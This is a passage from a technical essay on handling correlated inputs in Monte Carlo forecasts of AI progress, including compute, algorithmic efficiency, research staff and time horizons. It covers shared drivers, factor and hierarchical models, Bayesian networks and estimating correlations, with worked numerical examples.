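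*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises the possibility of a second direct link, also positive, because some innovations save more compute the larger the training run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an experiment from that paper comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Companies that scale up such a design will record algorithmic progress even if nobody invents anything new. The size of this effect is very uncertain because the evidence comes from small experiments, which the paper extrapolates by about five orders of magnitude to reach the largest training runs.

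### Estimates from the same data

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) is a good test of the third step. Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could accelerate with no growth in compute or human researchers, and finds that it does in 49% of 200,000 simulated draws. The simulation draws six inputs independently "since they come from unrelated data sources", but Tadepalli's list of sources shows some overlap.

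One input is the growth of AI's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures it. Another input, the share of that growth due to software, also depends on METR's measurements. Tadepalli calculates it from an estimate by Whitfill and colleagues, who used the trend in time horizons to put algorithmic progress at 1.27 a year in natural logarithms. Tadepalli adds compute growth of 1.50, taken from another source, for a total of 2.77 and a software share of 1.27/2.77, or 46%. If the measured growth in time horizon were 10% higher, and this raised the total by 10% as well, to 3.05, compute's part would still be 1.50, so software's share would be 51%. The growth credited to software is the growth in time horizon multiplied by software's share, so it would be 22% higher, not 10%.

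The two inputs are therefore positively correlated, but only partly, because Tadepalli uses horizon growth since 2023 and Whitfill and colleagues used a longer period. Omitting the correlation does little harm here, because learning either input exactly would remove at most 1% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates.

A more important pair is growth in AI's efficiency and growth in research effort, which on their own account for 45% and 11% of that uncertainty. Their data are separate, which rules out most shared measurement error. But in Tadepalli's model, research effort drives efficiency, so evidence that research effort had grown faster than reported would be some reason to raise the estimate of efficiency growth too.

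Shared data can also be hard to see when one measurement has been converted into another. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures into estimates of the company's compute. A forecaster who enters the power figures and the compute estimates as separate inputs may be using the same measurement twice.

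### Splitting an observed total

Estimation can also produce a strong negative correlation. This happens when a forecaster can observe only the combined effect of two causes and has to divide it between them. Let P be the yearly growth in AI capability, X the part due to compute and Y the part due to algorithms. The forecaster measures P, estimates X from other evidence, and calculates

Y = P − X.

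Any amount added to X comes off Y. If the errors in P and X are independent, with standard deviations s_P and s_X, then

Cov(X, Y) = −s_X², and the correlation is −s_X / √(s_X² + s_P²).

The more precisely the forecaster knows the total, the closer this correlation is to −1. It gives no information about how compute and algorithms affect each other.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale of capability. The most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). To separate the contribution of algorithms from that of compute, they measured how much capability compute adds by itself within three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Each family used a single training recipe at several sizes.

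The next table shows how the choice of family changes the split. The figures for compute's contribution are based on Tadepalli's assumption that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. The last column is the yearly factor by which better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability.

| Family | Capability per unit of log compute | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Total | Efficiency gain per year |
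|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 5× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 4× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 20× |

The split between compute and algorithms varies a great deal from row to row, but the total barely changes. Suppose a forecaster samples compute from the range 0.18 to 0.30 and, separately, algorithms from the range 0.26 to 0.40. The totals can then run from 0.44 to 0.70, and both of those extremes lie outside the 95% interval for the growth that Ho and colleagues observed. Sampling the two separately loses the information about the total, which is the best measured of the three quantities.

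The three figures for compute have a standard deviation of about 0.063, and the interval for the total implies one of about 0.056. The formula then gives a correlation of about −0.7. Drawing the inputs independently would give the total a standard deviation of about 0.105, nearly twice the value the interval implies. Three families are too few for a precise estimate, but the correlation is clearly negative.

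The error is larger if the forecasting model includes efficiency gains, as many do. Capability growth is then the return to compute multiplied by the sum of the logarithmic growth rates of compute and efficiency. Combining LLaMA 2's return of 0.20 with LLaMA 3.1's efficiency gain of 20× implies growth of 0.90 units a year. The opposite mismatch, LLaMA 3.1's return of 0.12 with LLaMA 2's efficiency gain of 4×, implies 0.35 units a year.

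Forecasting the total without the split works only while compute keeps growing at its past rate. If its logarithmic growth halved, the total would depend on the split, and the three rows of the table would give 0.44, 0.41 and 0.49. Mixing figures from different rows would widen the range to 0.35 to 0.55. The forecaster therefore needs both inputs, drawn as a pair from the same row.

Whitfill and colleagues also calculated algorithmic progress as a remainder. They estimated the growth in effective compute needed to explain the trend in time horizons, then divided it by the growth in training compute. This gave algorithmic progress of about 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval from about 2× to 37×. If training compute grew 4.5× a year, effective compute grew about 16×. If training compute had grown only 4× a year, the same calculation would have put algorithmic progress at about 4×.

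Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. Epoch AI's survey found error bars from about 1.1× to 300× a year, and its author's best guess is 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives 16× to 60×, based on the models that reach each level of capability with the least compute. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that the choice of performance threshold can change an estimate about tenfold, because more of the improvement is attributed to compute with an easy threshold and nearly all of it to algorithms with a hard one. A forecaster who takes algorithmic progress from one source and the return to compute from another should check that the two together reproduce the observed growth in capability.

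### Limits on a total

Inputs can also depend on one another because the real quantities they describe share a limited total, such as the supply of chips. A chip that one company rents is not available to another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which increased Anthropic's compute and reduced xAI's. When supply is short, unexpectedly fast growth at one company is a reason to expect slower growth at its rivals.

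The growth of the leading AI companies' compute depends on the chip industry's output, because the companies cannot use more compute than exists. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share is 20%, and a simulation draws growth of 4× a year for their compute and 2.5× for the world's, their compute would exceed the world's total within four years. As their share rises, their growth must come closer to that of world supply, so a long-range model needs a positive correlation between the two growth rates or an explicit cap on the companies' share.

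Parts of a total can be positively correlated when the total is uncertain. Suppose a company devotes either 5% or 20% of its research compute to final training runs, with equal probability, and the rest to experiments. If the total is known, more compute for training means less for experiments, and the correlation is −1. But if the total could also be half or double the central estimate, with equal probability and regardless of the split, the correlation between the logarithms of the two parts is about +0.6. A larger total raises both parts, and this outweighs the effect of the split. The correlation is negative only when the total is known more precisely than the split.

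### One forecaster's judgment

GAO, the US government's audit office, gives an example from project schedules. A planner may estimate the time needed for design, fabrication and testing from one assumption about how mature a technology is. If the technology is less mature than assumed, all three will take longer, so their durations should be long or short together in each draw.

Several estimates in an AI forecast can depend on the same assumption. A forecaster might estimate how long AI will need to master month-long programming tasks, to run experiments without help, and to choose good research directions. All three estimates could depend on whether skill at tasks that are easy to check carries over to tasks that are not. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as an open question, and it is possible that AI will become very good at optimizing algorithms without improving as much at other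 work. A forecaster who is wrong about this will probably err in the same direction on all three estimates. A broader worldview about AI can connect even more estimates.

GAO regards negative correlation as less common than positive correlation in programme management. AI forecasters should not assume the same of their models, because so many of the inputs come from dividing up one observed trend.

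### Series that rise together

Compute, spending, staff and capability have all risen steeply for years, so any two of them will have a correlation close to 1. This shows only that both went up. A simulation needs the correlation between their forecast errors, which measures whether one input tends to be higher than expected when the other is.

The correlation between two quantities' levels and the correlation between their growth rates can have opposite signs. Suppose that compute grows by factors of 5, 4, 5 and 4 in four successive years, while staff grow by factors of 2, 2.5, 2 and 2.5. Both series rise every year, so their rank correlation is 1. But staff grow more slowly in the years when compute grows faster, so the correlation between the yearly growth rates is −1. Two quantities known to rise at fixed rates would also have a rank correlation of 1, but they would contribute no uncertainty.

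Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, discusses the correlation between training dataset size and algorithm quality. Both have increased over time, but within a single year, it is unclear whether companies with better algorithms use more data or less. Companies that are good at handling data may also be good at algorithms, which would make the correlation positive. But a company that leads because of its algorithms has less need to gather more data, which would make the correlation negative.

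Estimates of progress depend heavily on the sign of the within-year correlation, which is unknown. In Whitfill's simulations, the true rate of progress was 45% a year, but the usual statistical method gave an estimate of 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill cautions that the exact size of these errors depends on how much algorithms vary between companies.

A common trend in two inputs can make the estimates of their effects negatively correlated. In an ordinary regression with two explanatory series, the correlation between the errors in the two estimated effects is the negative of the correlation between the series. If compute and the calendar year have a correlation of 0.95, the errors in their estimated effects have a correlation of −0.95. The data then give a good estimate of the combined effect but a poor estimate of how it divides between the two. Ho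 and colleagues used families of models with fixed algorithms to get around this problem.

A shared trend is still a reason to look for a shared driver, such as investment whose future course the forecaster does not know.

### A worked list for six inputs

The following model uses six uncertain inputs to estimate the number of years until AI reaches a required level of capability:

Years = (required capability − current capability) / (k × (s + p + r × n)).

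Here s is growth in spending on compute, p is growth in compute per dollar, and n is growth in research staff, all in logarithms. The return to research, r, is the algorithmic progress per unit of staff growth, and k is the capability gained per unit of log effective compute. The sixth input is the required capability level. The current capability level is known.

The table covers seven of the 15 pairs. The procedure gives no strong reason to expect dependence in the other eight, but they may still be dependent. The sign for spending and compute per dollar is the least certain, because over several years higher spending could also pay for new chip factories. The last column applies the sign rule to each pair separately.

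| Pair | Sign | Main reason | Range of dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending growth and staff growth | + | Common cause: revenue and investment pay for both, although a fixed budget would make them compete | Wider |
| Spending growth and compute per dollar | − | Direct link: while chips are scarce, extra demand raises their price | Narrower |
| Spending growth and return to research | + | Direct link: more compute allows more experiments per researcher | Wider |
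| Spending growth and capability per unit of compute | + | Direct link: more capable AI earns revenue that pays for compute | Wider |
| Staff growth and return to research | − | Same data: the forecaster divides past algorithmic progress by past staff growth to get the return | Narrower |
| Return to research and capability per unit of compute | − | Split total: crediting compute with more of past progress leaves less for algorithms | Narrower |
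| Capability per unit of compute and required capability | − | Shared judgment: a forecaster who doubts that scaling is enough may set a low gain and a high requirement | Wider |

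## Building shared drivers into the model

Most of the reasons in the worked list describe a mechanism, such as revenue that pays for both chips and researchers. A forecaster could turn each reason into a correlation and enter the number, or put the shared driver itself into the model and let the simulation produce the correlation. The driver can enter through an equation that computes one input from another, a common factor behind several inputs, or a common distribution for a group of similar inputs.

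### Computing one input from another

Some inputs do not need a separate distribution because the forecaster can calculate them from other inputs. For example, GAO's *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* (2020) describes a cost model that sets the cost of training as a proportion of the cost of hardware. The two costs then rise and fall together in every draw, so the forecaster does not have to enter a correlation.

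Cost estimators call the result functional correlation. Smith (2007), in *Examination of Functional Correlation And Its Impacts On Risk Analysis*, defines it as correlation that arises from a model's algebra. Slides from the Department of Energy (2025) contrast it with applied correlation, which an analyst sets between separate uncertain quantities. In one of Smith's models, the costs of two items depend on the same weight. The costs are uncorrelated while the weight is fixed but become correlated once it is uncertain.

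The equation determines the size of the correlation. Suppose that algorithmic progress Y depends on compute growth X:

Y = c + b·X + e,

where c and b are constants and e stands for everything else that affects Y, independently of X. The correlation between X and Y is then

b·s_X / √(b²·s_X² + s_e²).

If b is 0.6 and e has a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation is 0.62 when the standard deviation of compute growth is 0.4, but only 0.20 when it is 0.1. The more precisely the forecaster can predict compute growth, the weaker the correlation. An equation adjusts for this automatically, whereas a forecaster who had entered a correlation directly would have to estimate it again.

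Smith also built two versions of a cost model with the same point estimate. One version added up plain numbers with ranges around them, and the other calculated some costs from formulas. Even with no applied correlation, the total varied more in the formula version than in the plain version with every correlation set to 1. Correlation only changes how existing ranges combine, while an uncertain driver can also widen the ranges. Applying correlation raised the mean total by a few percent in the formula version but did not change it in the plain version.

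Compute-based takeoff models, such as Davidson's and GATE, use causal equations to connect investment, hardware and research. The effect of such an equation is easier to see in a simpler forecast of AI's time horizon.

### A forecast in which algorithms follow compute

Whitfill and colleagues asked how far a slowdown in compute would delay growth in AI's time horizon. They assume that the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C times an algorithmic multiplier A:

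Y = F(A × C).

They also assume that research on algorithms is limited by compute for experiments, E, and follows a standard economic model of how ideas accumulate:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β how much harder further progress becomes as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so in the long run

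growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that, with compute growing so quickly, algorithms approach this state with a half-life of months. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of total research compute, both grow at the same rate, g, and

growth of Y = k × (1 + λ/β) × g.

The parameter k is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Time horizons and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, which in this model implies that k did not change. If k stays constant, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon.

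To test whether k is constant, Whitfill and colleagues used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of several sizes share the same algorithms. They fitted one slope relating log time horizon to log training compute across 30 points, with a separate intercept for each combination of family and benchmark. The common slope explained 91% of the variation that the intercepts left unexplained. The points flattened at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same data, so larger models had less data relative to their size. Correcting for that raised the share explained to 95%.

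Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this decisive, since it rests on only two model families and the relationship may still curve. They also inferred the Qwen time horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama ones less carefully than METR usually does. More importantly, comparing models with the same algorithms cannot show whether algorithms improve more slowly when compute grows more slowly, and the forecast of a slowdown depends heavily on that link.

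Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, then continued the final year's growth rate. In their forecast, AI with a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the one-month horizon arrives seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows. When they let k decline as compute grows, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability increased from two years to seven.

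A model that drew compute growth and algorithmic progress separately would miss much of this delay. Suppose yearly compute growth has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4 in natural logarithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate k at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. The next table compares two simulations in which compute growth and algorithmic progress are both normally distributed. One calculates algorithmic progress as 0.95 times compute growth, and the other draws it separately from the same marginal distribution.

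| Result | Algorithms follow compute | Separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of yearly growth in time horizon | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Chance that this growth is less than half its mean | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Years for a hundredfold rise if compute grows as expected | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Years for a hundredfold rise if compute growth halves | 6.9 | 4.7 |

The two simulations agree as long as compute grows as expected. When compute growth halves, the simulation with separate draws keeps algorithmic progress at its old average, so the time horizon grows only 26% more slowly, compared with 50% in the other simulation.

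The link also removes a difficulty from the previous section, where a forecast that assumed slower compute growth depended on how the forecaster divided past progress between compute and algorithms. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, the uncertain split cancels out, and the forecaster needs only the past ratio of time-horizon growth to compute growth.

Adding human researchers to the model weakens the proportionality only slightly. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that if staff numbers kept growing at their old rate, halving compute growth would reduce time-horizon growth by about 45%. The problem would be more serious if AI systems did much of the research themselves. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the only limit on research. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps accelerating its own progress without more hardware.

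Evidence published since their paper casts doubt on both the constant trend and the compute-only assumption. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on METR's early 2026 revision, growth since 2024 has been much faster. An increase from 3.3-fold to tenfold a year would nearly double the logarithmic growth rate. Under strict proportionality, the growth rate of compute would also have to have nearly doubled. The post predicts that the pace will slow again once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of compute spending.

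Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also mentions a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, algorithmic progress may depend less on experiments than Whitfill and colleagues assume. It would probably still depend on compute to some extent, because AIs doing research need chips to run on. A change in the relationship may also be hard to detect, since METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

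### One factor behind several inputs

Often a forecaster knows that investment affects several inputs but cannot write a credible equation for each. A one-factor model needs only the strength of each effect. It expresses every input in standard deviations from its mean, as

X_i = a_i·F + √(1 − a_i²)·e_i.

F is the shared driver, and e_i is the part of input i that the driver does not explain. F and all the e_i are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number a_i, called a loading, lies between −1 and 1.

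Each input has a variance of a_i² + (1 − a_i²) = 1, so adding the driver does not change its marginal distribution. Any two inputs have only F in common, which makes their correlation a_i·a_j.

Suppose F is investment in AI, with illustrative loadings of 0.9 for compute growth, 0.6 for staff growth and 0.5 for algorithmic progress. The correlation is then 0.54 between compute and staff, 0.45 between compute and algorithms, and 0.30 between staff and algorithms.

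The forecaster converts X_i to ordinary units by multiplying it by the input's standard deviation and adding the input's mean. For example, the yearly growth rates, in natural logarithms, might have means of 1.4 for compute, 0.7 for staff and 1.2 for algorithms, with standard deviations of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. The forecaster can then estimate what would happen if investment fell below expectations by setting F to −1.5 and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

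| Input | Loading | Median yearly growth | Median if investment is 1.5 standard deviations low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.9 | 4.1× | 2.7× |
| Research staff | 0.6 | 2.0× | 1.7× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.5 | 3.3× | 2.5× |

The shared factor also widens the forecast for effective compute. The yearly logarithmic growth of effective compute is the sum of the growth in compute and in algorithmic efficiency. This sum has a standard deviation of 0.60 with the shared factor and 0.50 with separate draws.

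With a single shared factor, ten inputs need only ten loadings instead of 45 separate correlations, and the correlations those loadings imply are always consistent with one another. However, one factor can produce only certain patterns of correlation. For example, it cannot make three inputs all negatively correlated with each other.

It also omits direct links between inputs. In this example, an unexpected fall in chip prices would speed up compute growth through e_i but leave algorithmic progress unchanged, even though researchers could then run more experiments. A forecaster who thinks that link matters should make algorithmic progress depend on compute growth as well as investment.

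### Drawing similar inputs from a common distribution

A hierarchical model suits a group of inputs of the same kind, such as the growth rates of compute at five AI companies. The forecaster does not know the industry's average growth rate, m, or exactly how each company will differ from it. In each pass, the simulation draws m and then draws the five companies' growth rates from a distribution centred on m.

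If m has a standard deviation of s, and the companies differ from it with a standard deviation of t, the correlation between any two companies is

s² / (s² + t²).

With s = 0.3 and t = 0.2 in natural logarithms, the correlation is 0.69, and the average growth of the five companies has a standard deviation of 0.31. Drawing each company's growth separately would give only 0.16, because the uncertainty about the whole industry would then be independent for each company and would mostly cancel in the average.

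The same structure shows how news about one company should affect forecasts for the others. If the forecaster learned that one company would grow 0.4 faster than expected, the expected growth of each of the other four would rise by 0.69 × 0.4, or about 0.28.

So far, this is equivalent to a one-factor model with a loading of 0.83 for every company. A hierarchical model can also treat t, the standard deviation of the companies' growth rates around the industry average m, as uncertain. Suppose t could be either 0.1 or 0.5. In the draws where t is 0.5, all five companies are likely to be far from the industry average, some above it and some below. Their growth rates would therefore be dependent even if the forecaster knew m exactly and their correlations were zero.

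Measurements can have a nested structure too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes calculating confidence intervals by resampling families of tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. This accounts for similarities among the tasks in a family, but METR repeats the procedure independently for each AI model. If some tasks are harder than their recorded human times suggest, the time horizon estimates for several models will all be too low, and a forecaster who treats their intervals as independent will miss this shared error.

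### Risk events that affect several tasks

Some drivers are events that may or may not happen. Project analysts model these with the risk-driver method. They give each risk a probability and a range of multipliers, then assign it to every task or cost it would affect. If the risk occurs in a pass of the simulation, it changes all of those items together.

GAO illustrates the method with a programme to buy 32 unmanned aircraft. There is an 80% chance that materials will be late or defective, which would multiply the affected costs by between 1 and 1.3. There is a 15% chance of difficulty in hiring, which would multiply the affected costs by between 0.95 and 1.35. GAO also includes influences that are certain to affect costs, but by an unknown amount, such as labour productivity.

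GAO first estimated a range for each cost directly and found an 80% chance that the programme would cost no more than $2.79 billion. When it used risk drivers instead, the figure was $3.08 billion. The two versions also describe the risks differently, so correlation is not the only reason for the difference.

Applied to AI, the method could represent an investment slump that would lengthen both the construction of data centres and the development of new training methods. Suppose the slump has a 25% chance and multiplies both durations by 1.5. Apart from that, the durations are independent and lognormal, each with a log standard deviation of 0.2. The slump adds

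0.25 × 0.75 × (ln 1.5)² = 0.031

to the variance of each logarithm, which was 0.04 before. The whole of this addition is shared, so the correlation between the logarithms is 0.031/0.071, or 0.44. The forecaster never had to estimate that number.

There is a 10% chance that both tasks take at least 40% longer than their no-slump medians. The chance would be 4% if the forecaster kept each duration's marginal distribution but drew the two independently. Adding a risk that affected only one of the tasks would lower the correlation, to 0.36 if that risk had the same probability and effect as the slump.

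### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can combine events, quantities and causal links in one diagram. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs to it from every variable on which its probability directly depends, known as its parents. The arrows may not form a loop. The joint distribution is then the product of one distribution for each variable, given its parents:

P(X₁, …, X_n) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(X_n | parents of X_n).

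*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) shows how to simulate such a network. The simulation first draws values for the variables that have no parents, then draws each later variable given the values already drawn. Each pass uses only one expert's estimates, which keeps that expert's high or low answers together.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) presents a large map of the debate about catastrophic AI risk. The map connects hypotheses about hardware, paths to high-level machine intelligence, the speed of later progress, safety research and possible failures. High-level machine intelligence here means AI that can do almost all economically relevant information-processing work. The map's software can run Monte Carlo simulations once users supply probabilities.

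In the hardware part of the map, the compute available to an AI project is its budget divided by the cost of computing. Available compute affects several routes to high-level machine intelligence, including deep learning and algorithms that imitate evolution. The routes are therefore dependent, even though researchers might pursue each one separately.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance of abundant compute by some date. Each of two routes has a 40% chance of success by then if compute is abundant and a 5% chance if it is not, or 22.5% overall. With compute as a shared parent, the chance that at least one route succeeds is 37%, compared with 40% if the routes are independent. Learning that one route had failed would make abundant compute less likely and lower the other route's chance from 22.5% to 18.5%.

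Building the network can also improve the questions that forecasters ask experts. *Elicitation for modeling transformative AI risks*, another part of the project, considers an expert who gives one distribution for hardware progress if AI speeds up economic growth and a different one if it does not. Besides supplying the two distributions, that answer shows that the network should include an arrow from economic growth to hardware progress. When the paper was written, the researchers had tried their methods only among themselves.

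The arrows in the MTAIR map show that information about one variable changes the probability of another, but they do not always represent causes. Such arrows are enough to work out what to expect after learning a fact, but predicting the effect of a policy requires causal arrows. The ban on loops is another limitation, because hardware spending affects hardware costs and those costs affect later spending. A forecaster can represent this feedback by using separate variables for each year, though this makes the network much larger.

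Size is a problem for Bayesian networks in general. A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no parents needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of the parents' values. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks for setting limits on AI risk, but says they are underexplored in AI risk management and that a robust network will probably need many variables.

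A model can link events in a network and still leave out dependence among their estimated probabilities. *A model based approach to AI existential risk*, by MTAIR researchers, estimates the chance of catastrophe by multiplying six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps. It draws each probability from a distribution to represent expert disagreement. The six draws are independent, although the paper acknowledges that the covariances are probably not zero. The conditional probabilities account for how one event affects the next, but not for the possibility that a forecaster may be too pessimistic at every step.

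### Choosing between structure and a correlation matrix

A correlation matrix is hard to use for what-if questions because it shows how strongly each pair of inputs is correlated but not why. With the loadings above, compute growth and staff growth have a correlation of 0.54, so if compute growth were one standard deviation low, the matrix would imply that staff growth is 0.54 standard deviations low. That is a reasonable estimate for someone who does not know why compute slowed. But if the cause was a fire at a chip factory, companies might hire as many researchers as before. A model with separate terms for investment and chip supply can distinguish a supply problem like this from a fall in investment.

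The explanation is useful only if it is right. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that both the structure of catastrophic AI scenarios and the values of their key parameters are often contested. In the time-horizon example, halving compute growth leads to a wait of 6.9 years if algorithmic progress slows too, and 4.7 years if it does not. A forecaster who included the link by mistake would overestimate the wait by more than two years.

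One remedy is to treat the link itself as uncertain. A forecaster who is 60% confident that algorithms follow compute can include the link in 60% of the draws and leave it out of the rest. The average wait is then 6.0 years, and the range of results reflects the disagreement about whether the link exists.

Every added driver also needs evidence about how it will vary and how strongly it affects each input. A correlation of 0.54 between compute and staff fits loadings of 0.9 and 0.6, but it fits 0.6 and 0.9 equally well. The matrix would be the same in both cases, yet the effect of an investment slump would not. A third input helps, because in a one-factor model

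a₁² = r₁₂·r₁₃ / r₂₃.

With correlations of 0.54, 0.45 and 0.30, the formula gives 0.81, so the loading for compute is its square root, 0.9. If the formula gives a value above 1, a single factor cannot explain the three correlations.

*Handling Input Correlations in Pharmacoeconomic Models* bases the choice of method on how much the analyst knows. Its hierarchy starts with functional modelling, followed by joint distributions or copulas, then simpler ways of coupling the marginal distributions. In its examples, different dependence structures gave similar results, and the strength of the correlation mattered most. A forecaster who needs only the overall range, and has no credible explanation for the correlation, may therefore lose little by using a correlation matrix. Modelling shared drivers is easier to justify when the forecast must show how a slowdown, a policy or a shortage would affect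 several inputs.

GAO advises analysts to keep dependencies in the structure of the cost model and to assign correlations where the model omits a dependency.

### Counting a dependence twice

Using both methods creates a risk of counting the same dependence twice. Smith warns that a matrix on top of functional correlation exaggerates the effect of the inputs. In the one-factor example, investment already gives compute growth and algorithmic progress a correlation of 0.45. Suppose a forecaster finds an estimate of 0.45 in past data and also applies it to the two unexplained parts, e_i and e_j. The total correlation becomes

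0.45 + 0.45 × √(1 − 0.9²) × √(1 − 0.5²) = 0.62.

To avoid this, the forecaster should run the model without a matrix and measure the correlations that its structure produces, as both Smith and GAO recommend. Only the missing part should go into the matrix. If r is the total correlation that the evidence supports, the correlation between the unexplained parts should be

(r − a_i·a_j) / √((1 − a_i²)(1 − a_j²)).

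For a total of 0.6 in this example, the forecaster would enter 0.40. For a total of 0.45, the correct entry is zero.

Double counting can also widen the range of a single input. An expert's range for compute growth probably already allows for good and bad years of investment. If the forecaster adds 0.9·F to that range without reducing the unexplained part, the standard deviation rises by 35%. The factor √(1 − a_i²) in the one-factor model prevents this. GAO similarly warns about combining risk drivers with direct cost estimates, which may already include the same risks.

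Smith also describes correlation that enters by accident when an analyst reuses one uncertain variable in several formulas. Reusing a variable is correct if the formulas refer to the same unknown quantity, such as the failure rate of identical pumps, but not if the analyst used one "annual improvement" variable for both chip prices and algorithms merely because the two estimates were similar. Smith recommends checking the simulated values for unexplained correlations, which can reveal a variable that the analyst did not mean to share.

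## Estimating correlations from data and expert judgment

Once a forecaster has decided that two inputs are dependent, they still have to estimate how strong the dependence is, either as an entry in a correlation matrix or as a loading on a shared driver. Past data can provide this estimate for a few pairs. For most pairs in an AI forecast, the records are too short, and the forecaster has to rely partly or wholly on judgment.

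### Past forecast errors

A simulation needs the correlation between forecast errors, so the forecaster should collect errors rather than raw growth figures. The error for each past year is the actual growth minus the growth people expected, usually in logarithms. If compute grew fivefold in a year when forecasters expected fourfold growth, the error is ln(5/4), or 0.22. Where nobody published a forecast, the forecaster can reconstruct one by applying a simple rule, such as "the same growth as last year", to the data available at the time.

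Ten pairs of errors give only a rough estimate of the correlation. The usual confidence interval starts by transforming the sample correlation r into

z = ½ · ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

If the pairs are independent of one another and roughly jointly normal, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For ten pairs with a correlation of 0.5, z is 0.549 and its standard error is 0.378, so the 95% interval for z runs from −0.19 to 1.29. Converting the endpoints back to correlations gives an interval from −0.19 to 0.86.

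| Pairs of errors | 95% interval when the sample correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.19 to 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.07 to 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |

Ten pairs of observations are too few to establish even the sign of the correlation. In the gap-and-growth model with a median of eight years, the 80% interval is 4.0 to 16.1 years if the correlation is −0.19 and 6.1 to 10.5 years if it is 0.86.

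One unusual year can also largely determine the correlation estimated from a short record. Greenberg (2017), in *A "Common Risk Factor" Method to Estimate Correlations between Distributions*, a NASA presentation on cost estimating, shows a correlation of 0.88 between the errors of two cost formulas and warns that the data include an influential observation. If nine pairs of errors are uncorrelated and both errors in a tenth pair are five standard deviations above the mean of the other nine, Pearson's correlation for the ten pairs is 0.71. Spearman's is only 0.27 if the nine pairs are also uncorrelated in rank, so comparing the two measures is a quick check for such outliers.

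Overlapping forecasts reduce the effective sample size further. Ten five-year forecasts made in successive years cover only 14 years, less than three separate five-year periods, so their errors are far from independent and the true interval is much wider than the one in the table.

### Inputs from one fitted model

When two inputs are estimates from the same regression, the forecaster can calculate their correlation from the covariance matrix that statistical software reports for the estimates. The correlation is the covariance of the two estimates divided by the product of their standard errors.

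Take a straight line fitted to yearly values of log effective compute, from which the forecaster reads both today's level and the growth rate. If the scatter around the line is independent from year to year and equally large throughout, the correlation between the errors in the level and the growth rate is

d / √(v + d²),

where d is the time from the midpoint of the data to today and v is the variance of the dates. For ten yearly values ending today, d is 4.5 and v is 8.25, so the correlation is 0.84. A higher level means a smaller gap, so the estimated gap and growth rate have a correlation of −0.84, which widens the forecast.

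This figure depends only on the dates, so it has none of the sampling error that makes a correlation from ten forecast errors uncertain. But it covers only errors in estimating the past trend. If future growth might depart from the trend, the forecaster has to add that uncertainty separately, and it will usually weaken the correlation.

When a model has no convenient formula for the dependence among its parameters, a bootstrap can estimate it. The analyst draws a new data set from the original one, with replacement, refits the model, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. Each refit produces one row with a value for every parameter. In each pass, the simulation should pick one row and use all of its values. Drawing each parameter separately would destroy the dependence, as happened in Annis's first simulation of crack growth. Using whole rows also preserves curved relationships that a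 single correlation would miss.

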